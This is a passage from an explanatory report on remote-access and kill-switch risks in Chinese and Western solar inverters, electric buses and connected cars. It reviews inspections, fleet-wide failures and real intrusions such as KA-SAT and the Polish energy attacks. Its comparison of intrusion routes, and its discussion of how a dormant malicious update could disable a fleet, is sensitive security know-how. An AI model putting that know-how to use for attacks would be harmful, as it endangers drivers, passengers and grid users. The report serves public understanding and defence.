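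Even a thorough teardown might not establish intent, because a working radio connected to the controller could be a maintenance feature that someone forgot to document.

### What later inspections found

No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of this kind. The closest equivalent is a DOE analysis dated 20 January 2026, which the department gave to some energy companies but did not publish. Groom reports for Reuters that the DOE inspected about 30 inverters and found two that differed from their official documents. The department judged the differences "non-malicious and non-intentional" and found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality" in the inverters it examined.

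According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the DOE observed that "as built" documents often cover only activated communication features. It advised owners to check which connections their inverters can make and disable any they do not need.

The DOE did this work in response to the media reports, so it is the most direct test of them so far, and it favours the innocent explanation. If two in 30 inverters don't match their documentation for harmless reasons, an unlisted part is by itself weak evidence of sabotage.

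Thirty inverters is a small sample, though. If 5% of Chinese inverters contained a malicious radio and inspectors never missed one, the chance of finding none in 30 randomly chosen units would be 0.95^30, or about 21%. If 10% contained one, the chance would be about 4%. So the result is good evidence against a widespread practice but not against a rare one. An attacker targeting a single utility would need to alter only the units sent there.

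It is also unclear whether the DOE examined the same products Reuters' sources meant. Both accounts of the analysis mention only inverters, so neither explains the cellular radios in batteries, which were the most specific detail in the original story.

A week after the Reuters story, Denmark's energy trade association, Green Power Denmark, told the newspaper Berlingske that inspectors had found unexplained parts on imported circuit boards meant for energy supply equipment, according to doi.dk's *Electronics for the Danish energy sector contained mysterious parts* (2025). Jørgen Christensen, the association's technical director, told Reuters that he did not know how critical the discovery was or whether there were "bad intentions behind it".

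The association later said that the boards had nothing to do with solar inverters or the American reports. According to pv magazine, manufacturers designed them for a range of applications, which would fit the innocent explanation well. Christensen still said that the extra components should not be there. He would not say what the equipment was, citing the continuing investigation, and the association does not appear to have published a result since. The Danish case is therefore little help in deciding what was in the American inverters.

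Both episodes led to calls for better lists of parts. The DOE pointed to the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. Walburga Hemetsberger, chief executive of SolarPower Europe, told pv magazine that regular random checks should verify these inventories. The inventories would help an inspector find code that operates an unlisted radio, but they would not reveal a chip that no software uses yet, so a buyer would also need a list of the hardware.

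### Why a maker hardly needs a hidden part

Most inverters already have a documented connection to the maker's cloud. A maker that can send commands and firmware through that connection has little need for a secret radio. A European inverter manufacturer told PV Tech at a trade fair in Munich, a week before the Reuters story, that "inverter companies could switch off the grid if they want to."

Erika Langerová, who heads cybersecurity research at UCEEB, a research centre of the Czech Technical University in Prague, says in PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks?* that the biggest risk comes from the makers' cloud systems, with remote access as the central problem. She says many Chinese makers rush cheap products to market and neglect security. She still finds weak passwords and many flaws in the cloud platforms that manage the inverters. She considers the flaws at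 certain makers serious enough that an attack could cause at least local blackouts and, at worst, a national one.

An outsider who breaks into such a platform may gain much of the maker's access to the equipment. A badly protected cloud could therefore be useful to any attacker, unlike a hidden radio, which would mainly be useful to whoever installed it. Langerová regards Russia as more aggressive towards Europe than China is, and she thinks attackers from any country could exploit the flaws in European installations. She also says that none of this proves China intends to attack.

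Sungrow, one of the largest Chinese inverter makers, told PV Tech that independent experts regularly test its products and that its servers are in Frankfurt, so all data stay in the EU. This is a reasonable answer to worries about data, but it doesn't address who can send commands to the inverters. In principle, an employee in China with the right account could send them through a server in Frankfurt.

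Under a 2019 security scheme, China itself does not allow remote control of devices in its power grid, according to PV Tech. If that is accurate, Chinese officials also see ordinary remote access as a danger.

A hidden radio would matter most at large solar plants, where it would restore the direct access that operators usually take away from the maker once the plant is running. It would add very little in a house whose inverter is already connected to the maker's cloud. Installing one would also be risky, because the maker could lose its foreign customers if one convincing teardown exposed it, whereas a harmful command or update might pass for a mistake. A government that wanted to disable inverters abroad would therefore probably try the documented connection first and need a hidden one only where a firewall blocked it.

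The United States restricted new foreign-made inverters in July 2026. The case for this in the security assessment quoted by the federal communications regulator, the FCC (2026), rested on the supply chain and on inverters' ordinary remote connectivity, so American policy no longer depends on finding a secret part. According to the FCC, a revision in August made clear that the restriction also covers grid-connected inverters merely designed to accept a wired or wireless communication part.

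### The buses in the mountain

Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, examined a documented channel directly. It says in Fortune (2025) that it runs half of Norway's public transport. In the summer of 2025 it took two electric buses, a new Yutong from China and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands, into a disused mine at Sandvika, where they had no mobile connection and nobody outside could interfere. Bus-News reports that the project was called "Lion Cage".

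The testers wanted to know whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether an outsider could affect how they ran. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection, so the buses could not transmit pictures or video.

The VDL bus could not receive OTA updates, so a technician had to connect to it physically to change its software. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. ScandAsia adds that Yutong has this access for maintenance and that Ruter stressed there was no evidence of misuse.

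Ruter does not report that its testers stopped the bus this way, or claim that Yutong could steer or drive one. Other accounts claim more than Ruter does. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) quotes a German outlet as saying the test showed that 850 Yutong buses in Norway could be remotely controlled from China. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, writes that Yutong could disable the buses "remotely at will".

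The choice of buses also makes it hard to draw conclusions about Chinese vehicles, because the Yutong was three years newer and the only one with OTA updates. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* attributes the risk to the update technology rather than the country of origin, and notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also has OTA updates. Testing a new Yutong against a new European bus with OTA updates would be more informative. If the test showed that the two makers have similar access, as it might well do, buyers would still have to decide how far they trust each maker and its government.

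Ruter also found that the Yutong bus's systems had few links to one another and that only one route connected its critical functions to the outside world, so the bus was fairly easy to isolate. Ruter began to install a mechanism that delays incoming signals so its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. It expects this to become harder as buses gain driver assistance and their systems become more closely linked.

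The experts found another weakness outside the bus, in a Chinese software update platform whose clients include Yutong. The provider has since fixed it. Langerová's worry about inverters evidently applies to buses too, since a flaw in a shared platform could expose vehicles whose maker means no harm.

### Yutong's answer

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, the company said the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. It also said that its European data are on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

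Yutong's account is partly compatible with Ruter's findings. Its list of safety-critical systems leaves out the battery, and an electric bus without power will not move even if nobody has touched its propulsion controller. But Yutong also says that updates do not affect the vehicle's control systems, which conflicts with Ruter's statement that the maker has access to the control system for the battery and power supply. A published record of the messages sent from the telematics unit to the battery controller would show who is right.

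The approval requirement is a useful safeguard only if the bus itself enforces it. If only Yutong's server checks for the operator's approval, someone who controls the server could skip that step.

### Denmark and Britain follow up

The Norwegian test prompted the Danish civil protection agency to investigate. Electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reported that Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had 469 Chinese electric buses, 262 of them built by Yutong. The agency knew of no incidents, but it confirmed that connected equipment such as cameras, GPS and sensors could be vulnerable.

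In Britain, the Department for Transport and the National Cyber Security Centre investigated Yutong buses. By early January 2026 the press was reporting their view that someone in China could shut the buses down through the buses' internet connection. The government did not ban them. According to a summary on benborges.xyz (2026), Britain has about 700 Yutong buses, and government experts had no concrete evidence that anyone had used such a function or could control the buses through their main driving systems.

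The headlines overstated what inspectors found. *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'* (Chapman, 2026) described a built-in switch, although the concern was about an ordinary connection for software updates. It also presents "technically impossible" as the conclusion of the Norwegian investigation, when that was Yutong's reply to the investigation.

A British minister gave a calmer assessment in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 3 June 2026. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), she said that about 600 of England's 30,000 buses, or 2%, were Yutong buses, and that assessments by the Vehicle Certification Agency and the bus industry's trade body showed the risk was under control. Technicians install the buses' software updates in workshops and garages, not remotely.

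That practice would make it much harder to disable the whole fleet overnight with a bad update. It protects less against a remote command, which needs no update and which the experts did not rule out in January. If the SIM cards are still active, the buses may still be reachable remotely. The software that technicians install in the garage also still comes from Yutong, so operators would have to inspect it themselves, as Ruter plans to do, to find a fault or a hidden condition before it takes effect.

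## What happens when an update or an online service fails across a whole fleet?

Technicians update Britain's Yutong buses one garage at a time, but this method suits carmakers less now that so many of their vehicles' faults are in software. Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026), in *Patchlings*, report that software problems accounted for 46% of American vehicle recalls in 2024, up from 14.2% a year earlier, and affected 13.4 million vehicles.

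The share of recalls that makers fix by OTA update differs from the share caused by software faults, because some software faults still need a workshop and an update can sometimes work around a mechanical fault. In July 2024, Tesla recalled about 1.85 million cars in which a latch might fail to detect an open bonnet, and it remedied the problem with new software that warns the driver.

Recall records at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also show roughly how many cars one maker can reach with an update. In February 2024 Tesla used one to enlarge some dashboard warning lights in nearly 2.2 million cars, almost every car it had sold in the United States. The accidental failures known so far involved far fewer machines.

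### A Jeep update that cut the drive power

On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Owners soon reported error messages and a sudden loss of power while driving, according to Electrek. Some cars had to be towed to a dealer, and several dealers did not know about the update.

The fullest account is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the maker, FCA US, filed a week later. A fault in the telematics unit's software could leave the unit's communication with the hybrid controller incomplete, and the controller might then reset. If this happened on the road, the car lost drive power without warning. A badly handled exchange of messages was enough to stop the car, even without a stop command from the telematics unit.

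FCA US used its update records to identify 24,238 affected cars and estimated that all of them had the defect. By 15 October the company knew of 111 requests for customer assistance, 69 field reports and 55 other service records, and NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. Even if none of these overlap, they amount to only about 2% of the recalled cars. Other owners may have lost power without reporting it, but the defect evidently did not stop every car at once. FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries.

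The company opened its investigation on Tuesday 14 October, four days after the first complaints. NHTSA and its Canadian counterpart contacted it the same day, after noticing owners discussing the problem online. The company's chronology includes no earlier alarm from its own monitoring.

By the time FCA US filed the report on 17 October, it had stopped the power losses with what it called "an update to the backend policy". FCA US did not explain this server change in the filing, but it evidently kept the cars from running into the fault. The change worked only because the servers could still influence what the telematics units did.

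The permanent repair took longer. FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), a notice to dealers dated 23 October, stopped sales of affected new cars. The accompanying letter told owners that the remedy was not yet available and that they would have to book a dealer appointment once it was. According to the recall database Vehicle Safety Recalls, the company mailed its letters to owners on 20 November, nearly six weeks after the update, when the remedy was still in development.

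Part of this delay may be unavoidable. Liu and colleagues write that software for safety-critical controllers often needs months of retesting after a change. They have an interest in stressing the delay, because they are proposing a faster way to patch such controllers. But a maker whose update has just disabled cars has good reason not to rush the next one.

A power failure during an update can also leave a controller without working software. Liu and colleagues explain that a conventional update erases the controller's memory before writing the new version. Enough memory to hold a second copy of the software reduces this risk but makes the hardware more expensive.

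### The wrong file at Rivian

In November 2023, Rivian, an American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, sent out the wrong build of an update, with the wrong security certificates. One of its executives described this on Reddit as a "fat finger" error. The main screens went dark, and restarting the vehicles did not bring them back, though most of the affected vehicles could still drive.

Rivian had tested the correct build on a group of users, but owners received a different one. Because the rollout was gradual, the update had reached only about 3% of Rivian's vehicles when the company cancelled it, which limited the damage. Rivian warned that some cars might need physical repair.

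### The Porsches that would not start in Russia

At the end of November 2025, Porsche owners in several Russian cities found that their cars would not start or that the engine shut down. Hundreds of cars were affected, according to press reports. Rolf, a large Russian dealer group, traced the problem to the factory-fitted Vehicle Tracking System, an anti-theft unit that had lost its connection. It makes some sense for such a unit to block the engine when it loses contact, because a thief may jam its signal.

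Some Russians suspected sabotage. Rolf had no proof but said the failure might have been deliberate. Porsche had stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022, and a deliberate lock would have alarmed its customers everywhere else, so it is hard to see what Porsche would have gained.

Signal interference is another possibility. Russian authorities were jamming satellite navigation and cutting mobile internet at the time to hinder Ukrainian drones. But they had been doing so for months, and jamming should also have affected other brands with similar trackers. A third explanation is that a server, SIM contract or subscription that the tracking service relied on had lapsed because nobody was maintaining it for Russia any more. This seems the most likely of the three, and it would explain why cars failed in different cities at about the same time. Logs from a few of the tracking units could probably identify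 the cause.

Mechanics got cars running again by resetting or disabling the tracking unit, and some owners succeeded by disconnecting the battery for several hours. Someone had to work on each car in person, because Porsche could hardly have sent a remote fix to cars that had failed because they lost their connection.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis can fail together even when nobody has changed their software. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests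 created a backlog. Cars stood in junctions while they waited for an answer.

A resident complained to the city about a stalled Waymo at about 2:30 p.m., according to a San Francisco Standard article that Lightsource republished. Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it was suspending service, Mission Local (2025) reports, and it resumed the next day. At a city hearing in March 2026, which The Voice of San Francisco covered, Waymo said it had not paused sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It also said the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic.

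Waymo's data show 1,593 robotaxi stoppages during the December power outage in San Francisco. This figure covers only stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Just over 800 cars entered the blacked-out area, so there were about two stoppages per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted each stoppage as a separate car. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the whole Bay Area fleet at a little over 800.

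Most of the cars eventually moved without anyone touching them, but people had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

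Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 36 cars. That may be enough when cars have problems at different times, but in the San Francisco power cut hundreds had the same problem on the same afternoon. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators should have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

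Waymo chose to make its cars less dependent on staff. Chinmay Jain, a product director, told the hearing that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars no longer need to request help at traffic lights that have lost power. This should prevent a repeat of the December jam. But because one message now affects how every car behaves at those lights, a false message could do more harm than before.

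Some of the Waymo robotaxis that got stuck on 4 July 2026 ran out of charge near San Francisco's Presidio park and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, adds that they blocked traffic for hours. Even a perfect connection would not have got them moving, because their batteries were empty. A fleet stopped remotely could have the same problem if its cars kept drawing power while they waited.

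### The night the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, failed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At around 9 p.m., police began to receive reports of taxis stopping in traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police counted more than 100 and blamed a "system malfunction". Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, where passengers were afraid to get out. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers waited up to two hours.

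Baidu's support staff gave passengers little help. One car's screen displayed a message that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. A customer service agent told City News Service that they knew of no widespread fault and could investigate only with a vehicle number (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Passing traffic police rescued one passenger, who still paid the full fare.

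Industry analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected that a fault in the cloud connection or the software had triggered a "safe stop" in the cars. A Chinese column published a hundred days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the back end and stopped where they were. It gives no source, and Baidu had not explained the cause when Bloomberg reported on the case in April. A lost connection is plausible, but it probably did not affect the whole fleet, because Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan and only about a hundred stopped.

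Stopping may be sensible for one car that loses its connection on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous when a hundred cars stop at once and some are on a fast elevated road. The column mentions several rear-end collisions, although the police reported no injuries.

Reports of the recovery conflict. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) says the cars were operating normally the next morning. But *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the Wuhan service had closed while local authorities investigated. The column found most of the cars still parked under covers on 9 July. The cars could probably drive again within hours, but the service took months to regain permission. China had also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, and *La Chine autorise de nouveau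 la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisation resumed in July.

### What an attacker could do differently

| Case | Trigger | Machines | Time to detection | Time to recovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep 4xe, 2025 | Faulty update | 24,238 recalled | Four days from first complaints to investigation | Interim fix within a week; final repair pending after nearly six | Change on the servers, then a dealer visit |
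| Rivian, 2023 | Wrong build sent | About 3% of the fleet | About a day or less | No reliable figure | Physical repair possible for some |
| Porsche in Russia, 2025 | Probably a lapsed tracking service | Hundreds, by press reports | At once, by owners | Hours or days per car | By hand |
| Waymo, 2025 | Power cut and a backlog of requests | Just over 800 in the area | Almost at once by the public; over four hours to suspension | About a day | Mostly remote; at least 63 retrievals by hand |
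| Apollo Go, 2026 | Unexplained system fault | About 100 | Almost at once, by passengers | Probably hours for the cars; months for the service | Staff and police on the spot |

How long a failure lasts depends heavily on whether the remote channel still works. FCA US could protect its Jeeps remotely, whereas the Porsches needed a mechanic or an owner willing to spend time on the repair. The best-known example comes from ordinary computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not start properly and so could not receive the correction. Technicians spent days repairing them one by one.

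Cars would take longer. If a maker had to repair 2.2 million of them by hand and had 300 workshops that could each repair 50 a day, the work would take about 147 days. That assumes every car could get to a workshop, and many would need towing.

An attacker would try to cause this situation deliberately. The Jeep and Rivian faults appeared soon after installation, which gave the makers a chance to react. Malicious software could stay inactive until the whole fleet had it, then stop the cars at rush hour or during a storm. A gradual rollout would not reveal it. The software could also disable the update function. Before sending a fix through its servers, the maker would have to find out whether the attacker still controlled them, a check FCA US did not need because it could trust its own servers throughout.

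Accidents may also make attacks seem easier to spread than they are. The Jeep fault affected one model with one version of the software, and an attacker trying to stop a maker's entire range would need something that worked on many combinations of controllers. A stop function already built into all the maker's cars would remove much of that difficulty. The accidents don't show how hard it is for an outsider to get in, because the companies responsible already had access.

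## Have outsiders taken over these channels?

Outsiders have broken into remote channels several times since 2010 and used them against cars, satellite modems and power plants. The attacks on cars have been small, and the largest confirmed one affected just over a hundred vehicles. Security researchers have found ways into systems that served millions of cars and solar plants, but they reported the flaws to the makers instead of exploiting them. Their work is good evidence of how many machines were exposed, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could have done before someone noticed.

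### A hundred cars in Austin

The Texas break-in that Doctorow cites took place in February 2010. Customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, had cars that would not start or horns that would not stop honking. The dealership had fitted the cars with starter-interrupt boxes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Disgruntled employee hacks Webtech Plus, remotely disables 100+ cars*, the boxes received commands over a pager network and could disable the ignition or sound the horn, but could not stop a moving car.

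Carlton (2010), in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, reports that police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently laid off. Police said he had used a former colleague's password to reach more than 100 cars. Some owners missed work and had to pay for tow trucks. According to a fuller Wired report quoted by Schneier (2010) in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, the dealership had closed the man's own account when he left. He allegedly began by looking up particular customers, then found the list of all 1,100 people whose cars had the box and worked through it alphabetically.

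The case partly supports both Doctorow and Fulton in their disagreement about Deere's locks. One password exposed every customer, as Doctorow fears, but the intruder seems to have gone through the cars one by one, as Fulton expects, and reached only about a tenth of them. The trouble was first explained as a system fault, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010), and ended only when the dealership reset its passwords.

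### The modems behind the wind turbines

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder got in through a system for remote staff access and moved to the part of the network used to manage the modems. From there, the intruder sent commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Many dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

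Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, said at the 2023 Black Hat security conference that the attackers made their first failed attempts to log in the previous evening, only about half a day before the mass outage. They disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* puts the whole network at 110,000 to 120,000, so the attack disabled at least a third of it.

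Colaluca also revealed a second attack, which hindered the repair. The attackers flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so disconnected modems could not reconnect. FCA US and Rivian faced no such attack when they were trying to undo their own bad updates.

Some of the modems connected wind turbines to Enercon, the German company that makes and services them. Enercon said in a statement published on evwind.es that 5,800 turbines in central Europe, totalling 11 gigawatts of capacity, lost most of their remote monitoring and control. They kept generating electricity in automatic mode. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* says that the turbines malfunctioned, which is misleading because only the link to Enercon had failed.

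Enercon had restored that link to over 95% of the turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). A factory reset could fix a modem, but Viasat often found it quicker to send a new one. By the end of March, it had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to its distributors.

The turbines kept running because Enercon had designed them to work without a connection. The anti-theft units in the Russian Porsches required one, and turbines built that way would have stopped when the modems failed. Viasat could not have warned of this, because it did not know that a large wind farm depended on its service until the customer asked what had happened.

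### Wind and solar sites in Poland and Lithuania

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles cyberattacks. At each farm, they got in through the gateway that staff used for remote access, then damaged equipment in the substation that connects the farm to the grid.

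The most important targets were the controllers through which the grid operator monitors and directs a plant. The attackers deleted the files on some of them and loaded corrupted firmware onto others, which made those restart endlessly. They also disabled network converters at every site, wiped some of the computers that display a plant's condition, and in two cases damaged relays that protect the equipment from electrical faults. CERT Polska thinks at least part of the attack was automated.

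Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put that production at risk. It adds that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Some of the controllers could check the signature on new firmware, but no site had turned the check on, so code signing gave no protection. The attackers did not need the manufacturer's private key or its update server, because they could install the firmware from inside each site.

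The same attackers tried to wipe computers at a plant that produces heat and electricity for nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack shut down the plant's water treatment and a steam turbine that was generating electricity. Staff restored both quickly, and nobody lost heating. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) had reported in February, before this attack was disclosed, that the campaign had failed to affect generation.

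The attackers reached the smaller plant through a private mobile network, a section of a mobile operator's network reserved for one customer's devices. A wrong setting let any device on the network connect to any other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack through such a network, and says the same setting is common in Poland and widely used abroad. Vehicles and inverters with SIM cards may rely on similar networks, so their makers have reason to check the setting.

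CERT Polska attributes the campaign to a Russia-linked group that security companies call Static Tundra. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*, a security vendor's blog post, says the firms ESET and Dragos instead suspect Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Either way, the attackers were probably working for the Russian state.

The evidence from Lithuania is much weaker. In autumn 2024 a pro-Russian group called Just Evil claimed to have accessed the solar monitoring dashboards of 22 customers of Ignitis, the country's largest energy company. The customers included hospitals and military academies, according to the security company Cyble. pv Europe reports that Ignitis called the incident minor and said it did not disrupt generation. A monitoring dashboard may show only how much power a plant produces, so even if the claim is true, the group may not have been able to switch anything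 off.

### Ransom for Li Auto accounts

Extortionists in Russia have been taking over the accounts of owners of cars made by Li Auto, a Chinese company also known as Lixiang. The master account lets the owner unlock the car, start the engine and set the climate control by phone. Хакер's *Владельцы автомобилей Lixiang сталкиваются со взломом мастер-аккаунтов* (2025) reported a first wave in July 2025. One dealer had re-registered 47 accounts in a month, some after thefts, and the thieves were asking for about 250,000 roubles per account.

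A second wave followed in late October 2026. *В России массово взламывают кроссоверы Li Auto* (2026) reports at least 20 victims and ransoms of 35,000 to 45,000 roubles. Alexander Rasskazov, who co-founded an owners' club, told Kommersant that the true number of victims might be close to a hundred or higher. He thinks the thieves now prefer many small payments to a few large ones.

Press reports disagree on whether the cars still work. UA.News' *In Russia, there have been reports of widespread remote lockouts* says the engine cannot be started. *Häkkerid blokeerivad venelastel nende Hiina autode kasutamist*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, says this is true of only some cars. Rasskazov told Kommersant that owners can still drive with the physical key but lose navigation, music and other apps. A victim quoted in Life.ru's *Машина за 10 миллионов превратилась в «кирпич»* had lost driver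 assistance, automatic parking and the radio, and kept only the climate control.

The phone key probably explains most of the conflict between outlets. It stops working when someone else takes over the owner's account, so a driver who carries only a phone cannot start the car. One owner's phone key failed, but he used the physical key to get out of an underground car park. Once he was outside, the car displayed a message that it needed activation, and soon afterwards a man rang to demand 45,000 roubles. Another owner's instrument display went dark as he was driving out of a car park. Most of the coverage goes back to a single article by the Russian outlet Autonews and to Rasskazov, so the number of outlets on each side matters little.

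Even a car that still moves may be hard to use without its screen. ERR reports that in 2025 Li Auto and its Russian distributor, Sinomach Auto, were themselves considering remotely blocking the screens of cars imported without their permission. Sinomach's spokesman warned that this could make a car completely unusable, because drivers control its main functions by touchscreen. The companies have not announced a decision.

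Nobody has established how the thieves obtain the accounts. Suggested sources include leaked personal data and dishonest intermediaries who set up the accounts for Russian buyers. ERR says that only unofficial imports are at risk, but Rasskazov says that officially supplied cars are too. Sinomach has confirmed the problem and plans to verify who the lawful owners are. It also wants owners to log in with email addresses, as on the 2026 models, instead of Chinese phone numbers, but it has given no date for the change.

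### What researchers reached in cars

In the best-known demonstration, in July 2015, the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a laptop several miles away to cut the drive power of a Jeep Cherokee while a Wired journalist was driving it on a motorway in St. Louis. They had got in through the car's entertainment system over the mobile network, without going through the manufacturer's servers. They could also disable the brakes at low speed and turn the steering wheel when the car was in reverse.

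FCA US recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and posted USB sticks with corrected software to their owners. Sprint, the mobile operator, also blocked the route through its network, which protected the cars much sooner because owners did not have to install anything. The Jeep flaw, which researchers demonstrated in 2015, resembled the one that attackers exploited ten years later at the smaller Polish heating plant. In both cases, a mobile network let unrelated devices connect to one another.

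More recent research has concentrated on websites. In June 2024, Sam Curry and three colleagues found flaws in a web portal for Kia dealers. With only a car's licence plate number, they could take control of its remote functions in about 30 seconds. They could locate, unlock and start the car, sound its horn, and see the owner's name, phone number and address. The flaws affected millions of Kias. Kia fixed the flaws by mid-August, and the researchers published their findings in September.

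In November 2024, Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, got into a staff website for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. The site gave them similar powers over cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, along with a year of each car's location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, two months before the researchers published their findings.

In the Kia and Subaru cases, the researchers could use roughly the functions an owner has in the phone app. They did not show that they could stop a moving car or install new software. Access to the app's functions would be more useful to thieves and stalkers than to someone who wanted to stop traffic.

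Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You*, from July 2026, describes mass immobilisation as a more realistic danger than remote steering, because an attacker would have to get through several layers of security to reach the steering. The Jeep demonstration supports this, since the researchers could cut the power at motorway speed but could steer only in reverse.

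### What researchers reached in solar plants

In *60 Hurts per Second* (2024), the Romanian security company Bitdefender examined Solarman, a Chinese platform for monitoring and managing solar plants, and the inverter maker Deye's related platform. It found flaws that gave it access to every account on both platforms. Private owners' accounts only show data, but installers' accounts can control inverters and change their voltage and frequency settings, which is enough to switch an inverter off.

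Solarman's platform serves more than two million solar plants with a combined capacity of about 195 gigawatts, which Bitdefender describes as a fifth of the world's solar output. Even at full output, these plants would supply less than half of the electricity used in the United States, which is around 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of more than 450 gigawatts. Bitdefender's claim that they could power the country is therefore wrong.

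The figure also covers all the plants connected to the platform, some of which might not have accepted a harmful setting. Bitdefender inferred the risk of blackouts from the access it gained. That access was still serious, because one set of flaws exposed equipment from many brands that had licensed Solarman's system. Bitdefender says both companies have fixed the flaws.

In March 2025 another security company, Forescout, reported 46 new flaws in products and online services from three large inverter makers, the Chinese companies Sungrow and Growatt and the German company SMA. Some of the flaws would have let an outsider take over customers' accounts and, through them, their inverters. All three makers have since released fixes. SMA's flaws show that buying European equipment does not by itself remove this risk, although it may reduce the risk that a foreign government orders the maker to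 act.

Makers can fix a flaw in a web portal for all their customers at once, as Subaru did within a day. A flaw in the machines themselves remains until each one gets new software, which some owners never install. But even a quick fix can't undo an earlier break-in, and finding out whether someone else discovered Subaru's flaw first would require the company's own records.

### How the ways in compare

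| Way in | Where it happened | Machines within reach | What the intruder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's account | Li Auto | One car per account | Lock out the owner, use the app's functions |
| Dealer's staff account | Texas Auto Center | 1,100 cars | Block starting, sound the horn |
| Flaw in a web portal | Kia, Subaru, Solarman and Deye (research only) | Millions | Anything the portal allows, including grid settings for inverters |
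| Gateway at a power plant | Polish wind and solar farms | One site per gateway | Damage controllers, cut contact with the grid operator |
| Mobile network | Jeep (research only), smaller Polish heating plant | Devices on the same network | Cut a car's drive power, stop a turbine |
| Management network | Viasat | Most of a network's devices | Send commands to many devices at once |
| Update server | Viasat, by its later account | Every device that takes updates from it | Send harmful software |

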